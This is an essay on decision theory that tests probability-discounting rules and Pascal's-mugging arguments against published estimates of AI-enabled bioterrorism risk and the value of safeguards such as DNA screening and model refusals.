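The most direct way to reject fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero when making a decision, which philosophers call probability discounting or Nicolausian discounting. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714. It gives the St Petersburg game a sensible price by ignoring very improbable long runs of tosses. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should discount very small probabilities to zero whatever the stakes. N. J. J. Smith (2014) argues only that we may. On Smith's view, a critic can ignore a small enough risk of an attack but cannot call a government irrational for acting on it.

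Both views need a discounting threshold, the probability below which the rule ignores an outcome.

### The proposed thresholds

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) reports three proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's, which he thought nobody would worry about. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion (5 × 10<sup>−16</sup>), because he treats a fair coin landing tails fifty times in a row as something that will not happen. Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times Monton's.

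Buffon and Condorcet both base their thresholds on the chance of dying in a single day. A man with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day has about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, which is high enough to justify buying life insurance. Condorcet's daily figure comes to about 0.25% a year. It is therefore unclear whether we should compare their thresholds with the daily or the annual risk of an attack, and the choice will matter later.

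Monton considers the threshold subjective within reason. He thinks a threshold of 1/2 would be irrational, but that no single figure applies to everyone. Kosonen finds this more plausible for a person's own preferences than for ethics. On Monton's view, two officials could rationally hold different thresholds and so disagree about whether their government should count the same risk. Smith allows the threshold to vary between situations, and suggests that it might not apply at all to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. The number of people an epidemic could kill has finitely many possible values, from zero to about 8 billion, so on Smith's suggestion discounting might not apply to bioterrorism.

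A rule that ignores probabilities below a threshold still leads to fanaticism just above it, wherever the threshold is set. Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise, which is a fifth of Monton's threshold, so someone using that threshold would keep his wallet. If Pascal had put the chance at 1 in 1 quadrillion, the same person would have to hand over the wallet if the promised reward were large enough. A vague threshold makes this change less abrupt but does not remove it.

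*An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, defends discounting small probabilities without relying on a particular threshold. It argues that our evidence is usually too coarse to determine the probabilities of very unlikely outcomes, and that this sometimes justifies rounding them down to zero. On that account, the threshold would presumably be lower for asteroid impacts, which astronomers have measured for decades, than for engineered pandemics.

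### Three procedures

In this example, a year has a 1% chance of an attack that kills 2.5 million people (GovAI's average for an epidemic) and an assumed one-in-a-million chance of an attack that kills all 8 billion. Without discounting small probabilities, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 2.5 million + 0.000001 × 8 billion = 25,000 + 8,000 = 33,000.

The simplest procedure, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, deletes each outcome whose probability is below the threshold. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again, and calculates the expected value as usual. At Buffon's threshold, it deletes extinction and leaves 25,000 expected deaths.

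Beckstead and Thomas consider a more careful version, tail discounting, which discounts outcomes according to how extreme they are. It ranks outcomes from worst to best, removes an amount of probability equal to the threshold from each end, and calculates with the rest. The removed parts serve only to break ties. In the example, Buffon's threshold removes 0.01 percentage points from the bad end. Extinction accounts for 0.0001 of these, and the other 0.0099 come from the limited-casualty attack, whose probability falls to 0.9901%. After rescaling, about 24,760 expected deaths remain. Kosonen describes a similar method that shrinks extreme outcomes instead of removing them. It would count extinction as killing only 2.5 million people, the worst toll with a non-negligible probability, and so add 2.5 expected deaths to the 25,000.

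One can also discount states of the world, the circumstances that determine how each option turns out. One compares two options, groups all the states that lead to the same pair of results, and ignores any group that is too improbable. Suppose that a government can either do nothing or adopt a safeguard that would stop every attack. The group in which the safeguard saves 2.5 million people has a probability of 1%, and the group in which it saves everyone has a probability of one in a million. If the safeguard would stop only one attack in ten, these probabilities fall to 0.1% and one in 10 million, although attacks are as likely as before.

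The table shows the expected deaths that still count under each procedure, using the safeguard that stops every attack for the last column.

| Threshold | Discounting outcomes | Discounting tails | Discounting states | Does extinction count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | 25,000 | 24,760 | 25,000 | No |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | 25,000 | 24,990 | 25,000 | No |
| Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion | 33,000 | 33,000 | 33,000 | Yes |

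At a threshold of exactly one in a million, which is Lewis's benchmark, extinction would count only if the rule did not ignore probabilities equal to the threshold.

The cut from tail discounting is trivial in this example because every limited-casualty attack has the same death toll, but tolls in GovAI's model vary widely. With a 1% annual chance of an epidemic, removing the worst 0.01 percentage points of probability removes the worst one in a hundred epidemics. If death tolls follow the model's lognormal distribution, these account for about 18% of expected deaths. At GovAI's baseline of 0.15% a year, the same cut removes the worst one in fifteen epidemics, which account for about 46% of expected deaths. A government that adopted tail discounting with Buffon's threshold would still have to plan for an attack, but it could give the plan little more than half the weight it would have under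 expected value reasoning.

### The thresholds against the published estimates

The table applies Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds to both the annual and the daily probability. Applied daily, they correspond to about 3.6% and 0.25% a year. Monton's threshold gives the same results either way.

| Estimate | Per year | Buffon, annual | Buffon, daily | Condorcet, annual | Condorcet, daily | Monton |
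|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large epidemic: experts, if AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | Counts | Ignored | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Lone attackers: GovAI, if AI passes both tests | 1.0% | Counts | Ignored | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Large epidemic: experts' baseline in 2025 | 0.3% | Counts | Ignored | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Large epidemic: follow-up survey, after the trial result | 0.2% | Counts | Ignored | Counts | Ignored | Counts |
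| Lone attackers: GovAI baseline | 0.15% | Counts | Ignored | Counts | Ignored | Counts |
| Large epidemic: upper limit for the least worried quarter | 0.005% | Ignored | Ignored | Counts | Ignored | Counts |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen: biorisk experts | 0.013% | Counts | Ignored | Counts | Ignored | Counts |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen: superforecasters | 0.00013% | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
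| Extinction: Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest figure | 0.0000016% | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |

Every estimate in the table is above Monton's threshold. The lowest extinction estimate, 1.6 in 100 million, is about 30 million times higher. Of these three, Monton's is the fullest recent defence of discounting, but a critic who cites it to dismiss bioterrorism as Pascalian must choose a far higher threshold and defend it separately.

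Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds exclude none of the central estimates for a limited-casualty attack when applied to annual probabilities, but Buffon's excludes all of them when applied to daily probabilities. However, applying Buffon's threshold daily would also require a government to treat the risk of an epidemic with millions of deaths as zero every day, even if the probability were just under 3.6% a year and the government expected such an epidemic about once every 28 years.

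Discounting also treats all the risks it excludes as equal. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that an agent who ignores improbable states becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. In the table, the superforecasters' extinction estimate is about 80 times Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest figure. Anyone who applies Condorcet's threshold to annual risks gives both estimates zero weight.

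### Dividing a risk into parts

Suppose that the attack with a 1% annual chance could involve any of ten pathogens, begin in any of 100 cities and take place in any of 52 weeks. If all 52,000 combinations are equally likely, each has a probability of about 1 in 5 million. Someone who lists them as separate outcomes and applies Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold must ignore every one. The only outcome left is "no attack", which has a probability of 99%, so the expected death toll falls to zero even though listing the outcomes in more detail has not changed the risk.

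If one also divides "no attack" finely enough, no outcomes are left to calculate with. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, shows that this can happen in an ordinary bet. A machine picks a whole number at random from −1 up to some large limit, and the player receives that many dollars. With a limit of 20,000, the player can lose at most one dollar and gains about $10,000 on average. Yet each result has a probability of about 1 in 20,000, so anyone who applies Buffon's threshold has to ignore all of them.

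Counting two outcomes as different only if one is better than the other does not fully solve the problem. It treats equally deadly attacks in two cities as the same outcome and adds their probabilities, but it still separates a death toll of 2,500,000 from one of 2,500,001, which is slightly worse. If the 1% is spread over every toll from 100,000 to 10 million, the average probability of each exact toll is about one in a billion. Kosonen observes the same difficulty with human extinction, which would be slightly less bad if it happened a day later. Listing each date separately could make the probability of every entry negligible however likely extinction was, and she calls discounting on that basis absurd.

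Tail discounting avoids this problem because it uses cumulative probabilities. The chance of an attack at least as bad as a given one stays the same however finely the outcomes are divided by pathogen, city or death toll, so describing a 1% risk in more detail cannot cause it to be ignored. This is a strong reason to prefer tail discounting to naive discounting.

Discounting states has a different fault, because which circumstances one groups together depends on which options one compares. Kosonen gives an example with a threshold of 2% and a random number from 1 to 100:

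- Option A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2, and otherwise nothing.
- Option B always pays $10.
- Option C pays $1,000 on a 1, and otherwise $1.

A is better than B, because its 2% chance of $1,000 just reaches the threshold. B is better than C, because C does better on only one number, which has a 1% chance and is ignored. But C is better than A. In that comparison, a 1 and a 2 lead to different pairs of results, so each forms its own group with a 1% chance. Both groups are ignored, which leaves $1 from C against nothing from A. An agency that compared three safeguards two at a time could end up with the same circular ranking. Comparing all three together avoids this, but then adding C to the list can reverse the agency's ranking of A and B.

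Dividing a risk among people causes the same problem as in Stefánsson and Lundgren's lottery, so a government has to add up the risk to all its citizens before applying any threshold.

### Choosing the period

Tail discounting still depends on the time period chosen, because an attack this week and an attack this year are different events with different probabilities. A 1% annual risk is about 1 in 36,000 per day, which is below Buffon's threshold but above Condorcet's, and about 1 in 870,000 per hour, which is below both. Monton's threshold is so low that the risk falls below it only for periods shorter than two microseconds.

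Longer periods have the opposite effect. An extinction risk of one in a million per year adds up to more than Condorcet's threshold after seven years and Buffon's after 101. Over a long enough period the total would exceed any threshold, and Kosonen notes that humanity will almost certainly go extinct eventually.

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis recognises this problem and suggests that his benchmark may be too conservative. Perhaps a risk isn't Pascalian if its probability reaches one in a million "on at least one reasonable way to slice it". Even Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest extinction estimate reaches 1.6 in a million over a century, so it passes that test. The strictness of the test therefore depends on which periods one considers reasonable.

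A sensible period is the one over which the decision has its effects. Laws and vaccine factories have effects for much longer than a day, so daily probabilities are the wrong ones for judging them. A century is usually too long, because few safeguards against today's AI systems will still matter in 2126. For most biosecurity measures, a period between one year and a few decades seems right.

Defenders of discounting have their own reason to avoid assessing risk over short periods. Yoaav Isaacs (2016) objected that discounters go wrong when they face a series of choices. Lewis's careless pedestrian is an example, since the risk of each crossing is below Buffon's threshold but the risk over a lifetime is far above it. Smith and Monton replied that one should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case for dismissing bioterrorism. Governments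 make clearly similar decisions about biosecurity in every budget, so a discounter who accepts the reply should combine the risks over many years.

### Dominance and the money pump

Suppose a free measure would remove a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and have no other effect. Under naive discounting with Buffon's threshold, adopting the measure is no better than leaving the risk in place. This violates dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is never worse and might turn out better. Monton suggests adding a dominance rule for such cases. He also replies that expected utility theory itself conflicts with dominance when one option is better only in a state that is possible but has a probability of zero.

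Using the ignored outcomes to break ties handles the free measure, but Kosonen shows that it fails in a slightly more complicated case. Suppose the threshold is 3% and a ticket has a 50% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100. An improved ticket turns one percentage point of the chance of $10 into a chance of $100, so it has a 49% chance of $10 and a 2% chance of $100. Both chances of $100 fall below the threshold. After deleting them and rescaling, the original ticket is worth about $5.05 and the improved one $5.00, so the discounter picks the worse ticket without ever reaching the tie-break. Tail discounting values the two equally, and the tie-break then correctly favors the improved ticket.

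More seriously, tail discounting, like the other versions, violates Independence, the principle that if one gamble is better than another, a chance of the better gamble is preferable to the same chance of the worse one, all else equal. Kosonen (2024) argues in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that a discounter can lose money as a result.

Her argument, set out with numbers in the 2022 thesis, also applies to a government that uses Buffon's threshold. In this example, officials have a 1 in 8,000 chance of receiving a warning of a possible attack. After a warning, the chance of a catastrophe is 50% unless the government takes costly emergency measures. The government would then certainly act, because 50% is far above the threshold. Before any warning, it ignores the 1 in 16,000 chance of a catastrophe but not the 1 in 8,000 chance of having to pay for the emergency measures. It therefore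 prefers a future without those measures, and since it can predict that it would use them, it will pay a small sum to abolish its own power to do so.

The government has then paid for a result it could have had for free by keeping the power and not using it. It has also paid to remove its only protection from the catastrophe. The argument works however bad the catastrophe is. Evaluating similar choices together does not help, because the government is not facing a series of similar choices.

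A discounter could instead resolve in advance never to use the power and keep to that plan. Kosonen replies that this leads to untenable results. In this example, the government would have to do nothing even after a warning that there was a 50% chance of catastrophe.

She concludes that the money pump undermines discounting, and notes that much of her argument also applies to other theories that violate Independence. Fanatics are vulnerable to a money pump too, but only in games with infinitely many possible outcomes. The pump against discounting needs only a warning, a catastrophe and a modest sacrifice, and it resembles a real decision about emergency powers closely enough to count against discounting in practice as well as in theory.

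### Verdicts that depend on the division

Someone may accept these drawbacks and still discount small probabilities. A fair version of the rule would group attacks by severity rather than by pathogen or city, add up the risk across people, and use a period of at least a year. Under this version, every central estimate for a limited-casualty attack exceeds all three proposed thresholds. To dismiss GovAI's baseline, a critic would need a threshold above 0.15% for a single year, which is fifteen times Buffon's, or above 0.75% for a five-year programme. Even 0.005% a year, the upper limit for the least worried quarter of respondents, exceeds Buffon's threshold over three years.

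The weight given to the attack is less settled. Tail discounting at Buffon's threshold removes about 46% of the expected deaths in GovAI's baseline if the period is one year, but only about a fifth if the period is five years. Naive discounting might remove none of them if the categories are sensibly broad.

For extinction-level attacks, whether the probability is small enough to ignore depends on the period considered. The superforecasters' estimate is below Condorcet's threshold over one year but above it over six, and it reaches Buffon's threshold only over the whole period to 2100. The biorisk experts' estimate is above both thresholds over a single year, though only slightly above Buffon's.

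The verdict also depends on which other risks one includes. Kosonen argues that tail discounting does not ignore near-term extinction risks, because an outcome belongs to the bad tail only if the total chance of anything at least as bad is below the threshold. Toby Ord, whose estimates she cites, puts the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes at 1 in 6 over the next hundred years, or about 0.18% a year. Anyone who agrees with Ord, and thinks these catastrophes about as bad as extinction by a pathogen, has to accept that the total chance of something at least as bad as an extinction-level attack is well above Buffon's threshold. A measure that lowers the probability of such an attack by one in a million then counts in full, whereas a critic who considers bioterrorism alone would give it no weight, even with the same threshold and the same estimate of the risk.

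## Whether weak evidence is the real problem

A critic can accept that 1% is too large for any reasonable discounting threshold and still refuse to act on it, because an invented number is a poor guide. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. People would ask for their evidence before preparing for the landing. This objection is stronger than the one about fanaticism because it needs no threshold and applies to large probabilities too.

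### Small probabilities and invented ones

The philosopher Richard Chappell drew this distinction in a reply to Lewis's *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. He liked the one-in-a-million line but argued that far smaller probabilities can also deserve to be taken seriously if they rest on good evidence. In an election that affects N people, the chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly 1/N. As N grows, the chance falls about as fast as the benefit rises, so the case for voting stays much the same. If solid astronomical data gave a new asteroid-tracking programme a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction, Chappell would take that figure at face value too. He reserves the word "Pascalian" for tiny probabilities that are more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

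Chappell's rule accepts a probability if it is well grounded or if it is not ridiculously tiny. The central estimates for a limited-casualty attack pass on size alone, so a critic has to go further than Chappell and argue that poor grounding is enough to disqualify a probability. Another reply to Lewis comes close to this view. It attributes the mugging to the listener's helplessness, since he cannot check the mugger's claim until it is too late and cannot assign it a probability of zero. A layperson who hears experts disagree about AI may feel just as helpless, even if the probability they mention is 5%.

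### Shrinking a claimed 1%

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, proposed a way to handle poorly supported claims. One of his examples is a beer-ranking website that adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scores 3.78, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, the belief one holds before seeing evidence about a particular case.

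For estimates that don't come with a number of reviews, Karnofsky averages the prior and the estimate, weighting each by the inverse of its variance so that the more uncertain one counts for less. (Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the mathematics for him.) Suppose experience suggests that the value of one's actions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a mugger claims a value of X, and the error in his claim also has a standard deviation of X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so raising the claim makes the offer less attractive.

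The same method works for probabilities if one averages their logarithms. GovAI estimates a risk of 1.0% a year if AI passes both capability tests, while a sceptic might start from a prior centred on Lewis's line of one in a million. If both have a typical error (one standard deviation) of a factor of ten, the sceptic is about 95% sure, before seeing the estimate, that the risk lies between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. Because the two are equally uncertain, the combined distribution is centred halfway between 10<sup>−2</sup> and 10<sup>−6</sup> on a log scale, at 10<sup>−4</sup> or 0.01%. The probability to act on is the mean of this distribution, which is higher, at about 0.04%. That is less than 1/25 of GovAI's estimate but still almost 400 times Lewis's line.

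In the table, the estimate's error varies while the prior's typical error stays at a factor of ten. The last column shows where the prior would have to be centred for the result to be one in a million.

| Typical error in the 1% estimate | Result if the prior is centred on 1 in a million | Prior needed for a result of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 4 | 0.17% | about 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> |
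| Factor of 10 | 0.04% | 1 in 140 billion |
| Factor of 100 | 0.005% | 1 in 140 million |
| Unlimited, so the estimate counts for nothing | 0.0014% | 1 in 14 million |

GovAI's 90% interval implies a typical error of about a factor of four. That is probably too small, since individual answers in the follow-up survey of forecasters varied by a typical factor of about 50. A sceptic who thinks the estimate is wrong by a typical factor of ten needs a prior under which such an attack is expected only once in ten times the age of the universe. If the typical error is a factor of 100, the prior can be less extreme, but the sceptic must still be about 98% sure in advance that the annual risk is below 1 in 1.4 million. A narrower prior would shrink the estimate more, but Karnofsky warns that too strong a prior ignores new evidence.

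He also admits that choosing a prior is hard. The beer site's average is known, but nobody knows how accurate warnings about new technology are on average. In the discussion of his post, Lewis suggests asking how often people who raise grave concerns about an emerging technology are right. If only one such warning in 100 were right, and the risk were zero whenever a warning was wrong, the 1% would fall to 0.01%. For it to fall to one in a million, only one warning in 10,000 could be right.

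The size of the adjustment also depends on the shape of the prior. Toby Ord, commenting on Karnofsky's post, agreed with adjusting estimates but denied that the bell-shaped curve in the formula suits Pascal's mugging. A prior that gives extreme values more probability shrinks an extreme estimate less.

If a government chose to worry about bioterrorism because its estimated risk was the highest on a list, that is a further reason to shrink the estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Luke Muehlhauser explains why the option with the best estimate usually disappoints, even when every estimate is unbiased. The highest estimate is likely to be one that erred upwards. If ten risks were really equal and each estimate had a typical error of a factor of ten, the highest would on average be about 35 times too high, so an estimate of 1% would shrink to about 0.03%.

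### The sceptics' case, and the evidence since

The fullest sceptical review of the research is *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). It examines two claims, that language models help people find information and plan an attack, and that specialised biological tools help them design dangerous agents. It finds the studies speculative or limited in method. An early study with alarming results gave language models to a few small groups of students but had no comparison group using only the internet. Two later studies, with 45 and 100 participants, made that comparison and found no statistically significant benefit from the models. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" without giving full details. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four studies.

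Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but wrote that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase the risk. They called for better controls and for analysis of the whole sequence of steps from intention to harm.

Researchers have since supplied some of this. Anthropic has run several controlled trials in which people planned how to acquire a hypothetical weapon, with the internet as the baseline. In a 2026 trial, the company found that PhD-level biologists using its AI model scored 0.64 and those without it scored 0.37, although none of the plans was fully viable. GovAI's model covers the whole sequence of steps, but GovAI acknowledges that the inputs need better evidence. The review's finding that AI models add nothing significant to the internet is therefore out of date for written work by experts.

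The doubts about practical work by novices look better founded than they did in 2024, because Active Site's much larger trial found no significant benefit in the laboratory. No one has measured how a higher score on an exercise changes the chance of an attack. Transformer quotes Anthropic as admitting that it is "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", which the company blames partly on restricted access to information about potential attackers. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that variable biological data and the unwritten skills of laboratory work still make it hard to quantify what AI adds, or even to set a credible baseline. Many were nevertheless confident that safeguards could reduce the risk now.

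David Thorstad's doubts concern a different probability, Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk from biology. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes Ord's argument that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people who could include someone with "omnicidal tendencies" grows thousands or millions of times larger. That is a reason to expect the risk to rise, but it doesn't support Ord's 3.3% or any other particular figure. A reader commenting on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* points out that Thorstad writes mostly about extinction, and that AI could make a very deadly pandemic more likely even if the risk of extinction stayed tiny. The trials of 2025 and 2026 tested whether people could plan an attack or make a known kind of virus, not whether anyone could kill everybody, so they barely affect Thorstad's doubts.

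Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts in policy. They recognise three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: counting similar past events, deducing it from a reliable theory, or pointing to the forecaster's record. Estimates of asteroid risk can be justified, because astronomers can work out the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones and some well-understood physics. None of the three ways works for extinction caused by AI, the subject of their essay. They argue that a record of forecasting ordinary events does not help, because it cannot reveal that someone overstates the probability of rare ones. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability, and another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

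The evidence on the probability of AI-enabled bioterrorism is weaker than the evidence on asteroids but stronger than the evidence on AI extinction. Researchers can't count past AI-enabled epidemics, but they can count trained biologists and known plots, and can test how often novices succeed in a laboratory. The evidence is still weakest on attackers' motivation.

Experience since 2024 supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect. They think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful if the forecaster has a good record, and the record in biology is poor so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents erred in both directions. Their essay also suggests that forecasts of AI extinction depend mostly on people's prior views, because so little evidence could change their minds. In the follow-up survey on biology, however, more than half of those who answered again after the trial changed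 their estimates, perhaps partly to follow the group.

### Lowering the number and then using it

In the discussion of his post, Lewis replies to Chappell that doubt should change the probability estimate. Someone who finds the case for an AI risk outlandish can reduce the estimate, by orders of magnitude if necessary, and should then treat it like any other probability. This is better than refusing to give a number, because a government without an estimate still has to decide how much to spend, and spending nothing amounts to treating the risk as negligible.

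A reader should apply the discount only once, though. GovAI's 1.0% comes from a model, and a reader who distrusts the model should lower it. A forecaster who answers 0.3% has presumably already allowed for her own doubts, so lowering her figure for the same doubts would count them twice. A reader may still lower it for faults the forecaster could not see, such as how the organisers chose respondents. Karnofsky adds that agreement between unrelated lines of analysis justifies a smaller adjustment. Agreement between the survey and GovAI's model only partly qualifies, because the two share some inputs.

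Lewis doesn't answer everything in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and a lower probability estimate may be just as controversial as a higher one. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which harms companies and users who would benefit from such models. The argument is much weaker against a vaccine stockpile, which restricts nobody and would be useful in a natural pandemic. It is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for coercive measures than for public spending, but not a reason to think an attack less likely.

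Weak evidence is also a reason to fund more research. The Active Site trial, together with an exchange of forecasts, lowered the median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak, but no experiment could similarly lower our estimate of the chance that Pascal's mugger has magic powers.

### Does a mugging differ in kind?

Some philosophers think we reject the mugger for reasons that have nothing to do with how small the probability is. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, compares two offers. In one, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord will take your change and, if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now, release medicine for millions of children. Both offers will almost certainly come to nothing, and Kaczmarek stipulates that they have the same expected value.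 He would refuse the man's offer and accept the warlord's.

Kaczmarek explains that snow in Los Angeles would be surprising but would fit what we believe about the weather, whereas a successful spell would force us to scrap our understanding of the world. He therefore lets a rational person ignore outlandish possibilities, meaning those that occur only in models of the world that the person scarcely believes, but not events that are merely improbable. His principle still allows fanaticism about ordinary long shots. It does block the main tactic of Pascal's mugger, which is to keep raising the promised reward, because the promise must eventually become outlandish.

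A limited-casualty attack is not outlandish in this sense. It requires a known kind of virus, a capable person and a motive, all of which already exist. An AI-designed pathogen that killed everyone would be much more surprising. According to Transformer, experts doubt that even the best virologists could create a custom-made deadly pathogen with current models. But a pathogen that killed everyone would break no known law of nature, and many biologists who think it very unlikely could accept that someone had made one without abandoning their picture of the world. Under Kaczmarek's principle, we probably can't ignore that possibility either.

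Another commenter on Lewis's post says that if a minute's argument cuts a claimed 1% to 0.1%, and another minute cuts it to 0.01%, the listener should guess where the number would end up after an hour and use that. The bioterrorism estimates have not fallen this sharply. GovAI's reviewers lowered its 1.0% to 0.6%, and the follow-up survey's estimate ended a third lower than it began. If each further round cut the estimate by another third, it would take about nineteen rounds to bring the survey's 0.2% down to one in a million.

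In the same discussion, a commenter called Sanjay proposes a reversal test. If an argument for an action supports an incompatible action equally well, he treats it as a Pascal's mugging and ignores it. The original mugger's offer fails this test because Pascal can just as easily imagine an unseen "anti-mugger" who will reward him even more generously for keeping his wallet, and he has no reason to favour the mugger he met. Sanjay also uses the test to reject work on AI safety in an imaginary world where human-level AI is extremely remote, because nobody there could tell whether the work would help or do harm. More research can still pass the test when other actions fail it.

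The test has a weakness as a reply to fanatics, because a large enough stake would make even a slight difference between the two arguments decisive. Only if the arguments were exactly equal would their expected values cancel, and then nobody would need a special rule. An epidemic's death toll has a limit, so a slight imbalance has only a limited effect, and the test becomes a useful check on whether a measure would do more good than harm.

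The argument that a measure would reduce the risk of bioterrorism is stronger for some measures than for others. It is strong for screening orders for synthetic DNA, since nobody has an equally good argument that selling dangerous sequences without checks would prevent attacks. It is probably also strong for AI systems that refuse dangerous requests, although they may refuse a scientist working on a vaccine too. Defensive research on dangerous pathogens is more doubtful, because it trains people in skills an attacker could use and can cause accidents. Public warnings might prompt governments to prepare, but they might also give an attacker the idea.

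Broad limits on AI development come closest to failing. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such limits are likely to increase existential risk, although advocates claim the opposite. A reader replied that if the evidence is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it is also too uncertain to support that prediction. Anyone who proposes such limits to prevent bioterrorism therefore needs evidence about their effects, which a higher estimate of the risk of an attack cannot provide.

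## The probability of an attack and the difference a safeguard makes

A government that accepts GovAI's estimate of 1.0% a year still has to ask how much of that risk its spending can remove. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney describes the hard cases as a choice between making the world somewhat better for certain and slightly shifting the odds from a terrible outcome towards a far better one. With a planet-killing asteroid, the shift is small because a collision is so unlikely that even a perfect defence would barely reduce the risk. Nuclear war may be fairly likely, but a young diplomat who devotes her career to preventing it will almost certainly not change whether it happens.

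Published estimates put the probability of a limited-casualty attack closer to that of nuclear war than to that of an asteroid strike. If the annual risk of an attack is 1% and a safeguard would stop one attack in ten, someone who contributes a millionth of the safeguard lowers that risk by only one in a billion. A critic may call that reduction Pascalian, but it is one person's effect, and the attack itself would still have a probability of about 1% a year.

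### Governments and the whole industry

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about a package of measures that only governments and the industry as a whole could put in place. AI companies would have to protect their models against jailbreaking (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and keep the weights of their most capable models closed, so that nobody could download them and remove their safeguards. The major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

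If AI has enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the package lowers the median estimate of the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points, or about 1 in 120. This removes roughly two-thirds of the total risk and almost nine-tenths of what AI had added to the 0.3% baseline. If every epidemic killed only the minimum of 100,000 people, the package would save 850 lives a year in expectation. The experts also expected the package to bring the risk close to the baseline if AI had enabled only 10% of non-experts to do this.

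These are forecasts of how well safeguards would work, and the forecasters misjudged both how soon AI would match virologists and how much it would help novices. The benefit also depends on AI reaching the stated capability. Someone who gives that a 10% chance, and assumes no benefit otherwise, should expect a reduction of 0.085 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,200. That estimate would have to be 850 times too high for the true reduction to be as low as one in a million.

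### A single developer

One AI company cannot put the package of safeguards in place alone, because someone its model refuses can try a rival's model, or download an open one and run it without safeguards.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company acting alone achieves 1% of the package's effect. This figure doesn't come from a study, but it would be correct if half of the package's effect came from safeguards on AI models, a fifth of would-be attackers relied on this company's model, and nine in ten of those it refused found equally good help elsewhere (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1). The company would then lower the annual risk by 0.0085 percentage points, or about 1 in 12,000. If 999 in 1,000 found such help instead of nine in ten, perhaps because an equally capable open model was available, the reduction would be just under one in a million.

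The company's share also depends on what its rivals do. If attackers try five equally capable models from different companies in turn until one helps them, safeguards prevent nothing until all five companies have adopted them. The fifth company's safeguards then prevent every attack that depends on such help, but they would be useless without the other four companies' safeguards. Once all five have safeguards, any company that drops them brings back the whole risk, so it can't excuse itself by saying that its own effect is tiny.

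### A single donor

Tarsney works through a much smaller contribution, a gift to reduce the risk of human extinction. He starts with the 1% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament, and assumes that biotechnology accounts for a tenth of it, or 0.1%. From Millett and Snyder-Beattie he takes the estimate that $250 billion would cut this risk by 1% of itself, which is 0.001 percentage points. If every dollar does equally much, one dollar lowers the probability of extinction by

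0.001 × 0.01 ÷ (2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) = 4 × 10<sup>−17</sup>.

A gift of $1 lowers the probability by 1 in 25 quadrillion. A gift of $3,500, roughly the cost of saving one life through the best public health programmes, lowers it by 1.4 in 10<sup>13</sup>, or about 1 in 7 trillion.

Tarsney's starting risk may be too high. In the tournament, the same superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens specifically was 0.01%, a tenth of Tarsney's figure. Using that estimate would give 4 in 10<sup>18</sup> per dollar. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range of starting risks gives values from 8 in 10<sup>16</sup> down to 6 in 10<sup>20</sup>.

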